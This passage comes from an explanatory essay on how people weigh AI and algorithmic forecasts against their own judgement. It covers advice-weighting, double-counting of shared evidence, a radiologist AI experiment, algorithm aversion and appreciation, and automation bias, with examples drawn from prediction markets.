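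The planners' software looked only at past sales, so a planner who knew about a promotion almost certainly had information the software lacked. An AI agent that searches the news before forecasting in a prediction market will already have found most promotions, inspections and cancelled orders. Large, specific changes to the forecast are probably still justified, but people who consult such an agent should expect to make fewer of them.

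### One weight for every question

Psychologists run judge-advisor experiments to study how people use advice. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final answer. The researcher then calculates the weight on advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moved. In one such experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. Someone who first guessed 70 kilograms, saw advice of 80 and answered 73 would have a weight on advice of 0.3.

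A weight of around 0.3 on advice is also fairly typical of such experiments. Because equally accurate forecasters deserve equal weight, researchers usually conclude that people underweight advice. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv explained this by noting that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Private information can't justify the underweighting in most of these experiments, because the participant and the adviser look at the same photograph.

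Outside the laboratory, people can be right to put a low weight on advice, and the measure can hide their good judgement. The factory resident who correctly goes from 55% to 67% after seeing the agent's forecast of 40% has moved away from the advice, so the weight is (67 − 55) / (40 − 55), or −0.8. Researchers commonly round negative weights up to zero, which would give this resident the same score as someone who ignored the agent.

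In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested whether people change the weight they give an algorithm's prediction when they have private information. Participants in the online experiment predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. Sometimes they also had valuable information that the algorithm lacked.

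The participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight whether or not their private information was valuable. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice-weighting. Participants therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something important and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

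Giving the agent's forecast the same weight on every question makes the combined forecast less accurate, as two examples show. Suppose that on both questions the agent forecasts 40% and the person's first estimate is 55%. On the first question, the person has seen the surveyors, and the right probability is 67%. On the second, the person has only skimmed the articles that the agent read properly, and the right probability is 40%. The last column gives the average Brier penalty for deviating from the right probability.

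| What the person does | First question | Second question | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent | 55% | 55% | 0.018 |
| Moves halfway | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0.021 |
| Uses the best constant weight (one ninth) | 53% | 53% | 0.018 |
| Adopts the agent's forecast | 40% | 40% | 0.036 |
| Starts from the agent and adds only private information | 67% | 40% | 0 |

Even the best constant weight barely improves on ignoring the agent. The weight formula has the same limit, so it suits a person who can't tell which of their disagreements with the agent come from private information. Someone who can tell should do better than they would with any constant weight.

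The experiment doesn't show how experienced forecasters behave with money at stake, or that everyone moves toward the forecast by the same fraction every time. In experiments where people could revise their estimates after seeing advice, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that people often keep their own answer on one question, split the difference on the next and switch completely on a third. The weight people give to advice can vary a great deal without depending on what they know.

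The habit seems possible to change. In two further experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, showing participants which facts the algorithm used cut prediction error by 25%, and steering them to use only their private information when they departed from its forecast cut error by 34%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who gives up averaging can make the opposite mistake. Suppose an event starts out at 50%, and a person reads a report that raises it to 70%. An agent reads the same report and also arrives at 70%. If the person takes the agent's forecast as fresh support, they multiply the odds:

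(7 / 3) × (7 / 3) = 49 / 9, or 84%

The right answer is still 70%, because there is only one report. The agent's agreement means the person probably read it correctly, but it adds no new facts about the event. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two opinions as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same facts.

Averaging two forecasts of 70% gives 70%, which avoids counting shared evidence twice. But if the forecasts are based on separate evidence, 70% is too low and the right answer is 84%. No rule that uses only the two numbers can be right in both cases, so the person has to know what evidence each number is based on.

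In a laboratory experiment published in 2019, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people notice shared evidence. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated readings, but some saw the readings only after intermediaries had averaged the first one with each of the others. If the readings were 12, 4, 4 and 4, which average 6, these participants would see 12, 8, 8 and 8. They had enough information to recover the original readings, but many simply averaged the numbers they saw, which gives 9 in this example, and so counted the first reading several times.

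Whether two judgements rest on the same evidence can change the combined probability by much more than a few percentage points. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. After two alarms based on separate evidence, it is 83%. If both alarms come from the same smudge on the same scan, the second adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%.

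#### When a forecast helps, harms or replaces the person

Amin and colleagues built a model to work out when correlation neglect is bad enough that people would be better off without the AI's forecast. In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number by averaging some of the many clues to it, all equally informative. They have some clues in common, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

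Call the number of clues the person has *h* and the number the AI has *a*, and let *c* be the number they share, so that the overlap is *c* / *a*. People also know something before they look at any clues, and this general knowledge is worth a further *p* clues. The average squared error, which plays the role of the Brier score, is then proportional to

- 1 / (*p* + *h*) for the person alone
- 1 / (*p* + *a*) for the AI alone
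- 1 / *T* + 2*c* / *T*² for a person who sees the AI's estimate and neglects the overlap, where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The first part of the last formula is the error this person would have if no clues were shared, and the second is the error added by the shared clues.

Suppose the general knowledge is worth 10 clues and the person has 10 more. Errors in the table are scaled so that the person alone scores 100, and anything lower is an improvement. The last column is for an ideal user, who knows how large the overlap is and allows for it.

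| AI's clues | Of these, the person already has | AI alone | Person who neglects the overlap | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 133 | 86 | 86 |
| 5 | 4 | 133 | 106 | 99 |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 102 | 95 |
| 20 | 4 | 67 | 60 | 59 |
| 20 | 10 | 67 | 75 | 67 |

An ideal user never does worse by looking at the AI's estimate. Anyone else gains what the ideal user would, minus whatever they lose by using the estimate less well. In the second row, the AI has only one new clue, from which an ideal user gains 1 point. A person who double-counts the other four clues does 7 points worse than the ideal user, and so ends up 6 points worse off than with no AI.

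The model gives exact conditions for each outcome. If the overlap is below one half, seeing the AI's estimate always helps, however weak the AI. If it is above one half, a weak AI does harm, and its estimate helps only when

*a* > (*p* + *h*) × (2 × overlap − 1)

With the numbers in the table and an overlap of 80%, the AI would need more than 12 clues.

A person is redundant when the AI's own estimate beats that of a person who has seen it and double-counts the clues they share. How good the AI has to be for this depends on the overlap. In the same example, it needs about 31 clues if the overlap is 20%, about 14 if it is 50%, and 10, the same as the person, if it is 75%. Above 75%, the person and the AI should never work together in this way, and whichever has more clues should answer alone. In general, this cut-off for the overlap is 1/2 + *h* / (2(*p* + *h*)), so it's higher for people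 who know more.

Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, handing the decision to the AI alone eventually becomes unavoidable unless people learn to use it better. This holds only if enough clues are accessible to the AI, because the AI in their model can't collect any others. Suppose a person has 10 clues, and five of them are things no AI can find out, like the state of a station platform. Suppose also that there are 10 accessible clues in total, including the person's other five. The overlap is 50%, so the AI would need about 14 clues to make the person redundant, but it can get only 10. Even with all 10, the AI alone has an error of 100, while the person who sees its estimate has an error of 89.

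How much a forecaster's information overlaps with the AI's is probably more important than the AI's accuracy, and easier to think about. Someone who follows politics through the same newspapers that an agent searches has a high overlap with it, while the metro reader who walks past the station has a lower one. In the model, a better agent doesn't necessarily change the overlap, because when an AI gathers more clues from the same sources, the share already familiar to the forecaster stays about the same.

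But the model assumes that double-counting is the only mistake people make. It assumes they know exactly how good the AI is and give its estimate the weight it would deserve if its evidence were separate from their own. Real people may give the estimate less weight, which would make double-counting less harmful, or more weight, which would make it worse.

### The radiologist experiment

The most thorough test of both errors comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; earlier version released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients.

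The radiologists always saw the X-ray. They also saw the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, chosen at random. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to any patient's history, so the history was private information in the sense used here. The radiologists gave their own probability for each condition on a sliding scale.

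Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. The panel read every case, along with the patient's history, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of one radiologist's probability and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so using both could have improved accuracy.

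Seeing the AI's probability shrank the average gap between it and the radiologists' answers by 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. Distrust doesn't seem to explain why the AI didn't help, since only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

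The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists did better with the AI's forecast when it put the probability of the condition close to zero, and worse when it put the probability somewhere in the middle. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the forecast, while those who had already been confident that the patient didn't have the condition did worse.

#### Two errors at once

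To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI, in most of them at least two weeks apart. They fitted a formula in which the radiologist adds up evidence on the scale of log odds, where multiplying odds becomes addition:

final log odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds of the radiologist's own probability)

An ideal reader has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and counts as "evidence from the AI" only what its forecast adds to their own reading of the X-ray. The radiologists differed from this in both respects. The best estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so they gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. And the formula fitted their answers best when the evidence from the AI ignored the overlap, as though the AI had looked at a different X-ray. (The 0.26 isn't a weight on advice. It scales the evidence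 in the AI's forecast, not the distance between two forecasts.)

Neglecting the overlap often makes people move too far, which could offset the other error, which makes them move too little. But it can also send them in the wrong direction.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 70% chance that the patient has it, while the AI's forecast from the same image is 40%. The radiologist should probably lower the estimate, because the AI's forecast already reflects the shadow and is lower than one would expect for an image that looks like a 70% case to a trained eye. If the radiologist instead treated the forecast as independent evidence, it would raise the odds by a factor of about 2.7, because 40% is above the usual 20%, and the estimate would rise to 86%. With the estimated weights of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's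 own judgement, the estimate rises to 73%.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what an ideal reader would have done with the AI's forecast, compared with a reader who neglects the overlap:

| A reader who neglects the overlap would | Share of readings | Change in average distance from the panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Move the right way, but no further than the ideal reader | 25% | −0.095 (better) |
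| Move the right way, but further than the ideal reader | 52% | +0.032 (worse) |
| Move the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 (worse) |

The improvements in the first group were large, but it contained only a quarter of the readings, and losses in the other two groups cancelled out the gains.

Underweighting the AI couldn't by itself have produced these losses, because someone who moves in the right direction but stops short still ends up closer to the truth. The researchers therefore attribute the losses to the neglected overlap. An experiment that measured only the weight radiologists gave the AI would have missed this, and might have led to advice that they should trust it more. Radiologists who followed that advice while still neglecting the overlap would have moved further in the wrong direction in nearly a quarter of the readings.

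About 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI's help. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would improve, according to a reanalysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, but people with a realistic idea of their own accuracy tended to gain more.

#### Splitting the work instead

If people combine forecasts badly, it may be better to let either the person or the machine decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's probability, the cost of a radiologist's time and the harm from a missed diagnosis. Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who never saw its forecast. Even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only about half of the cases, usually without the AI. Radiologists who combined the AI's forecast with their own judgement ideally would have shared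 many more of the difficult cases with it.

A forecaster could divide questions in a similar way, adopting the agent's forecast on subjects they know only from the news and making their own forecast first where they have seen something for themselves. This would lose some information, but they would not have to estimate how much their knowledge overlaps with the agent's on each question.

The radiologists could get less from their AI than most people can get from an agent today. It was an image classifier that gave a probability without reasons, and they couldn't tell it about a patient's cough and ask for a new estimate. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their case for having people and AI work separately may not hold for generative AI.

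## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Knowing that a forecast came from a machine can change how much people use it, however accurate it is, and psychologists have found effects in both directions. Algorithm aversion means using an algorithm's forecast less than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when people think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person.

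Most of this research comes from outside prediction markets. The "algorithm" is usually a statistical formula or an average of other people's guesses, not a language model.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw real applications from past students, with details such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how each student had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

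Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off they were, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and their errors, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's to determine their bonus for ten more students, and the choice applied to all ten. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

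The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and almost twice as large on a second task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it. Watching a person forecast did not make participants less likely to choose that person. Participants who saw both were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them had watched it do better.

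One possible reason is that people expect too much of algorithms. The largest experiment, with 1,036 participants, asked them to estimate how well they and the model would do on the airline task:

| | Estimate by people who had seen no forecasts | Estimate by people who had seen both | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model ranks exactly right, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States the participant ranks exactly right, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
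| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Participant's average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People at first greatly overestimated how often the model would be exactly right, so some loss of confidence was reasonable. But this doesn't justify choosing their own forecasts over the model's, because those who had seen both perform still thought, on average, that the model's errors were smaller than their own and that it would get more states exactly right.

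Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen it make forecasts, and only 55% if they had. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

Pride isn't the whole explanation, because the same thing happened when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. They seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though that comparison is between separate experiments.

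### A small amount of control

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had participants forecast how high school students ranked on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model's forecasts over their own when they couldn't change the model's. The share was 76% when they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could completely overrule half of them.

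A larger online experiment varied how much participants could adjust the forecasts:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Participants apparently wanted some say in the forecast but didn't care much how large it was. They also became more accurate, because more of them used the model.

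The same trade-off works for probabilities. Needlessly moving a good forecast by two or three percentage points barely worsens its Brier score, while refusing to use a more accurate agent can worsen the score far more. Letting people make small, pointless adjustments is therefore worthwhile if it gets them to use a better forecast.

Another group in the first experiment saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it however they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for participants who had faced the all-or-nothing choice and made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. So most people refused to let the model replace them, but those who could treat it as advice used it heavily. Some of that agreement may be anchoring, since they saw the model's forecast before forming their own opinion.

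These participants had read about the model's errors but hadn't yet experienced them. In a third experiment, people used the model for ten forecasts and then learned how well they had done. Those who had been free to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again.

### The same advice with a different label

Logg and colleagues tested the effect of the label alone. They took the average of earlier participants' guesses and told some people it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. They then measured how much weight each group gave the advice.

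| What participants estimated | Weight when the advice came from "people" | Weight when it came from "an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight, from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's position in next week's chart | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive or funny someone would find a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

People gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, even when the advice was about romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

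The "people" in these experiments were ordinary participants, however, and the preference can reverse when the human adviser is an expert. In 2009 Dilek Önkal and colleagues found that people gave more weight to a forecast from a human expert than to one from a statistical method. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, which collects such results, puts the weight on the statistical advice in that experiment at 0.28, although it also notes that the participants knew the advice was good. An AI agent might therefore seem more attractive next to an anonymous trader than next to a superforecaster.

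People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still underuse it much more. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. Participants should have given the single person's estimate a weight of about one half, but they gave it 0.24. They should have given the algorithm's estimate a weight of almost 1, because their own guess only added one more opinion to 314, but they gave it 0.34.

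#### Experts and people's own opinions

Participants' preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone how the model had performed. They found that 88% chose the model when the alternative was another participant, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. Participants were about equally confident in the model in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in another participant.

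Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals from the US government. The questions included whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 and whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The advice came from forecasters in a large tournament and again carried one of the two labels.

The public gave more weight to the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, between 0.15 and 0.30 for the algorithm according to the same collection of results. They were just as reluctant to revise their forecasts on the Tesla question, which was outside their field, so any private information they had about foreign policy would not fully explain their reluctance.

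When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the public's final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. This comparison rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened. The low weights the professionals gave the advice are better evidence than the accuracy scores. They suggest that experienced forecasters who ignore an agent may be reluctant to take advice in general, rather than dislike machines.

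### How both results can be true

The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than those names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model to the human, or were about evenly split, before they had seen any mistakes. They became averse to the model after watching it perform, but many later papers cite these 2015 experiments as if they had found a general distrust of algorithms.

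The experiments also measured different behaviour. Someone who must choose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own can use the algorithm only by giving up their own judgement completely, while someone revising an estimate can move a third of the way towards the algorithm's. A person could easily refuse to give up their own forecasts but still revise an estimate, with the same opinion of the algorithm in both cases.

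In a 2017 experiment by Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol, participants made forecasts with advice from either a person or a computer. They used the two kinds of advice about equally overall, but after bad advice they reduced their reliance on the computer more than on the person. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, participants relied more on an algorithm than on a crowd, particularly for difficult questions, but bad advice again reduced later reliance on the algorithm more than on the crowd.

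People don't always trust algorithms more at first and forgive them less. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that learning the outcomes turned people against algorithms in tasks where they forecast from facts about each case, like the student applications. Studies in which people extended a series of past figures, such as monthly sales, found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets suggest that the method may be responsible, because researchers asked people to choose a source in the first kind of study and measured how they used advice in the second. Method can't fully explain the difference, since Prahl and Van Swol measured the use of advice and still found that it fell more sharply when the advice came from a computer.

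### Forecasts of world events

Questions about politics and economics are closer to what people trade on in prediction markets. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events, received advice and could then revise their forecasts. They also asked participants whether they preferred human or algorithmic advisers.

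Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they could also choose a hybrid of human and algorithmic sources, which they preferred on both subjects. But participants' preference for a source didn't affect how much its advice persuaded them.

How the advice compared with the participant's own forecast did matter, including the distance between the two numbers and how confident the adviser was relative to the participant. In the metro example, this suggests that the reader's reaction to the agent's 75% would depend more on the 30-point gap from 45%, and on how sure the agent seemed, than on the agent being an AI.

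*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises three earlier studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time after receiving advice. The advice combined the judgements of many forecasters and would have improved accuracy on average. The label again made no difference. As in Soll and Larrick's experiments, a low average weight on advice can result from people ignoring the advice on some questions and using it on others.

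Himmelstein expected that offering hybrid human–algorithm advice would lead people to revise their forecasts more often and make them more accurate, because people said they wanted that kind of advice. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) tested this in two experiments where people first had to request advice from an adviser of their choice. People tended to choose the hybrid when it was available, but those who did revised no differently from those who chose another source, and having the hybrid available did not improve accuracy.

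Charging for advice had a clearer effect. People asked for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask. They may have saved their requests for questions they felt unsure about, or taken the advice more seriously because they had paid for it.

Asking people whether they trust AI forecasts is therefore a poor way to find out whether they use them. Most traders could say in a survey that they distrust AI on elections, yet move their estimates towards every AI election forecast they see. Neglect of good advice from algorithms is also easy to mistake for bias against them. People in these studies neglected good advice from humans too, and didn't treat algorithms less fairly.

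### Do people react to modern AI in the same way?

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, ran the experiment that comes closest to showing how people read an agent's public record. They showed 900 people a series of records, each listing eight successes and failures in order, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. One group learned that the records came from ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot predicting whether share prices would rise or fall. A second group learned that people had made the predictions, and a third that the successes were rolls of a die above a hidden number. All three groups saw the same 24 records.

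People who saw human records were 61 percentage points more likely to count on the next outcome when most of the eight outcomes had been successes than when most had been failures. The difference was 56 points for AI and 30 points for dice. The small gap between humans and AI wasn't statistically significant in a simple comparison of the groups, but it was in a more detailed regression.

In the regression, the odds that a participant would count on the next prediction after a record of mostly failures were about 17% lower for a human than for an AI. If anything, people held a bad record against the human slightly more, which runs against algorithm aversion.

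People also reacted very little to whether a human's or an AI's successes came early or late in the record, and they reacted in the same way to both. With dice, they became less willing to count on them when the successes came late, as if a failure were due.

In the second part, participants learned how many of their 24 guesses had been correct and chose whether an AI or a human would supply one final record. Herold and colleagues had arranged the outcomes so that the most common answers were mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the other half.

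| Records in the first part | Chose AI after bad results | Chose AI after good results |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47% | 65% |
| Human | 88% | 75% |
| Dice | 84% | 79% |

Bad results made people less likely than good results did to stay with the source they had been using, whether AI or human. The share who stayed with AI was 18 percentage points lower among those who had seen AI records, and the share who stayed with humans was 13 points lower among those who had seen human records. The difference between these two drops wasn't significant. Most people who had seen no AI records wanted to try the AI, whether their results had been good or bad.

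This experiment is a fairly strong reason to doubt that people always punish machines more than humans. But participants received feedback on their own guesses, not on the forecaster's accuracy, so someone who had correctly expected an AI to fail would have counted that as a success. Participants also had no forecasts of their own to use instead, while in the 2015 experiments the alternative was often the participant's own judgement.

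A 2025 meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues helps to explain why results differ between tasks. They pooled 163 studies of attitudes to AI and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't require attention to individual circumstances. By that account, people should be fairly open to AI forecasts of inflation or election results, where everyone needs the same answer.

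#### Agents that explain themselves

Some of the reasons people gave for distrusting formulas apply less well to language-model agents. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and, in some experiments, detecting exceptions. These were sensible objections to a fixed formula, but an agent that searches the news can find out about an exceptional event, and its developers may correct a weakness after a bad forecast.

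A rationale can also help people see why a forecast was wrong. When the student model was 20 percentiles off, participants saw only the size of the error. If the metro line opens late, someone with the agent's rationale can check whether the agent misread the contract's rules or simply gave a 25% chance to something that then happened. Only a misreading is a good reason to trust the agent much less. It is unclear whether people would use a rationale this way, and a fluent one might just as easily persuade them to excuse a bad forecast.

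The existing experiments with language-model assistants can't show how much of people's response to advice is due to the adviser being an AI, because they have no group that received the same advice from a human. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) had 991 people forecast with the help of such assistants, but the comparison group also used a language model, a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions.

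People may also judge an agent by the company behind it. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes a retirement investment task in which people's use of AI advice depended on how expert and trustworthy they thought the provider was. A trader might keep using a well-known forecasting company's agent after a loss that would make them abandon an unknown developer's agent.

### When an agent's losing trades are public

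No published experiment appears to have tested how people in a prediction market respond to an AI agent's losses. Such a test would matter because public trading records make mistakes unusually visible.

Losing trades are also a misleading sign of bad forecasting. Consider three agents that each buy YES in 20 markets at a single price, before fees:

| Price paid | True chance of YES | Expected number of losing trades | Average result per contract |
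|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 15% | 17 | 5 cents profit |
| 60 cents | 75% | 5 | 15 cents profit |
| 90 cents | 85% | 3 | 5 cents loss |

The agent with the fewest losing trades is the only one that loses money. The agent that buys at 10 cents loses 17 times out of 20 and still makes a 50% profit on what it spends. A person who reacts to each visible mistake would quickly abandon this agent and perhaps move to the one that buys at 90 cents.

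Bad runs are common even for a very good agent. If the agent that buys at 60 cents makes 20 unrelated trades, the chance that it loses three in a row is about 20%. It is useful to compare the agent's wins with the number that the prices implied. A buyer with no special skill should win about 12 of 20 contracts bought at 60 cents, and this agent should win about 15. The difference is only three wins, so a single bad week is weak evidence of the agent's skill.

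How people react to an agent will probably depend on what they use it for. Letting an agent trade with one's own money is like the choice in the 2015 experiments, because the user gives up their own judgement and then sees the agent's mistakes. Aversion seems most likely there, and letting the user change each trade within a limit might reduce it. Reading an agent's probability before entering one's own is more like the geopolitical experiments, in which the source of the advice made no difference to how people revised their forecasts.

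Many regular traders also resemble the security professionals more than the general public, since they forecast often and have their own opinions. They might ignore an agent after a loss without being averse to algorithms. Testing this would require showing one group of traders a losing record attributed to an AI and another group the same record attributed to a person, then measuring how far each group moved towards the next forecast.

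## Automation bias, and what happened when forecasters were given machine forecasts

Traders who abandon a good agent after a few losses give up useful forecasts. The opposite mistake, which psychologists call automation bias, is to accept an agent's output without checking it and so adopt its errors. Psychologists look for two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output when other available information contradicts it. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it.

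The metro reader could make either error. Suppose the agent's 75% relies on a news report that trains will run in June, but the report is about test runs and the contract pays only if the line carries passengers. A reader who could see this in the report but adopts 75% anyway makes a commission error. Suppose instead the drivers' union has called a strike vote and the agent hasn't found out. A reader who normally follows the local news but skips it because the agent has supplied a long summary makes an omission error.

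### The flight simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched for gauges moving into a red zone.

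Half of the participants also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid got 88 right, failed to announce six and got six wrong. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
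| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports the alarming error rates but omits the result in the last row, that the aided group did better overall. People can show a strong automation bias and still do better with the machine than without it. Assuming participants had kept following the aid as closely, these figures imply that it would have stopped helping only if it had failed on about one event in five.

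Participants followed the aid even though they underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain their errors. Nor did the aid free their attention for other work, since it didn't improve their joystick performance or make the session feel easier.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In a simulated flight that Aviation Today describes, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they knew of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards they said that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown.

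### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people put less effort into shared tasks, and treat the computer as a teammate who is already watching the gauges. Another is that they see the computer as an authority. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that omission errors came from reduced vigilance, and that commission errors came partly from not checking the other instruments and partly from believing that the machine's judgement was better.

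Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained the findings mainly in terms of attention. In the experiments they reviewed, people monitored a machine poorly when they had other tasks, especially if the machine had been consistently reliable. People with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever seems to be under control. When they are busy, checking the machine takes attention from their other work, and the machine's good record makes checking seem less necessary. Experts were susceptible too, and practice didn't eliminate the problem.

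The habit of not checking also reinforces itself. Most unchecked outputs from a reliable machine do no harm, and each harmless one seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary. A trader who uses one good agent to follow thirty markets has a heavy workload and an agent with a good record, and both encourage the habit.

### Agreement is not evidence of bias

Someone who agrees with an accurate agent almost all the time may be using it well. Suppose an agent reads the settlement rules of 100 contracts and gets 94 right. A user who accepts every reading makes six mistakes. A user who checks each contract and catches four of the errors makes only two mistakes, but still agrees with the agent 96 times. The two users differ only on contracts the agent misread, so a test of automation bias needs cases where the machine is wrong.

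Automation bias is harder to identify when the machine's output is a probability, because a single outcome rarely shows that a forecast was wrong. Researchers can instead plant errors in the forecasts, or compare how far people move their own estimates towards those of good and bad forecasters over many questions.

They also need to know what people would have forecast without the machine. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this well. Students gave a forecast and a confidence rating both before and after an opportunity to get advice. The first forecast determined 25% of their score, so they had a reason to take it seriously.

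### Statistical forecasts in a geopolitical tournament

The largest forecasting trials come from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran to find out whether people and statistical models forecast better together. One team built SAGE, a platform where people forecast things like exchange rates, oil prices and election results.

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, analysed about seven months of forecasts by unpaid volunteers. Everyone saw a chart of past values. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, also saw a machine forecast and the range in which the value would probably fall. The forecast came from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series forward from its own past.

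Nobody recorded what these people thought before they saw the machine's forecast, so the researchers used the forecasts of the group that didn't see it as an estimate. They then worked out which weight on advice best explained the difference between the groups. The average weight was 0.14, which would move the metro reader from 45% to only 49% after seeing the agent's 75%.

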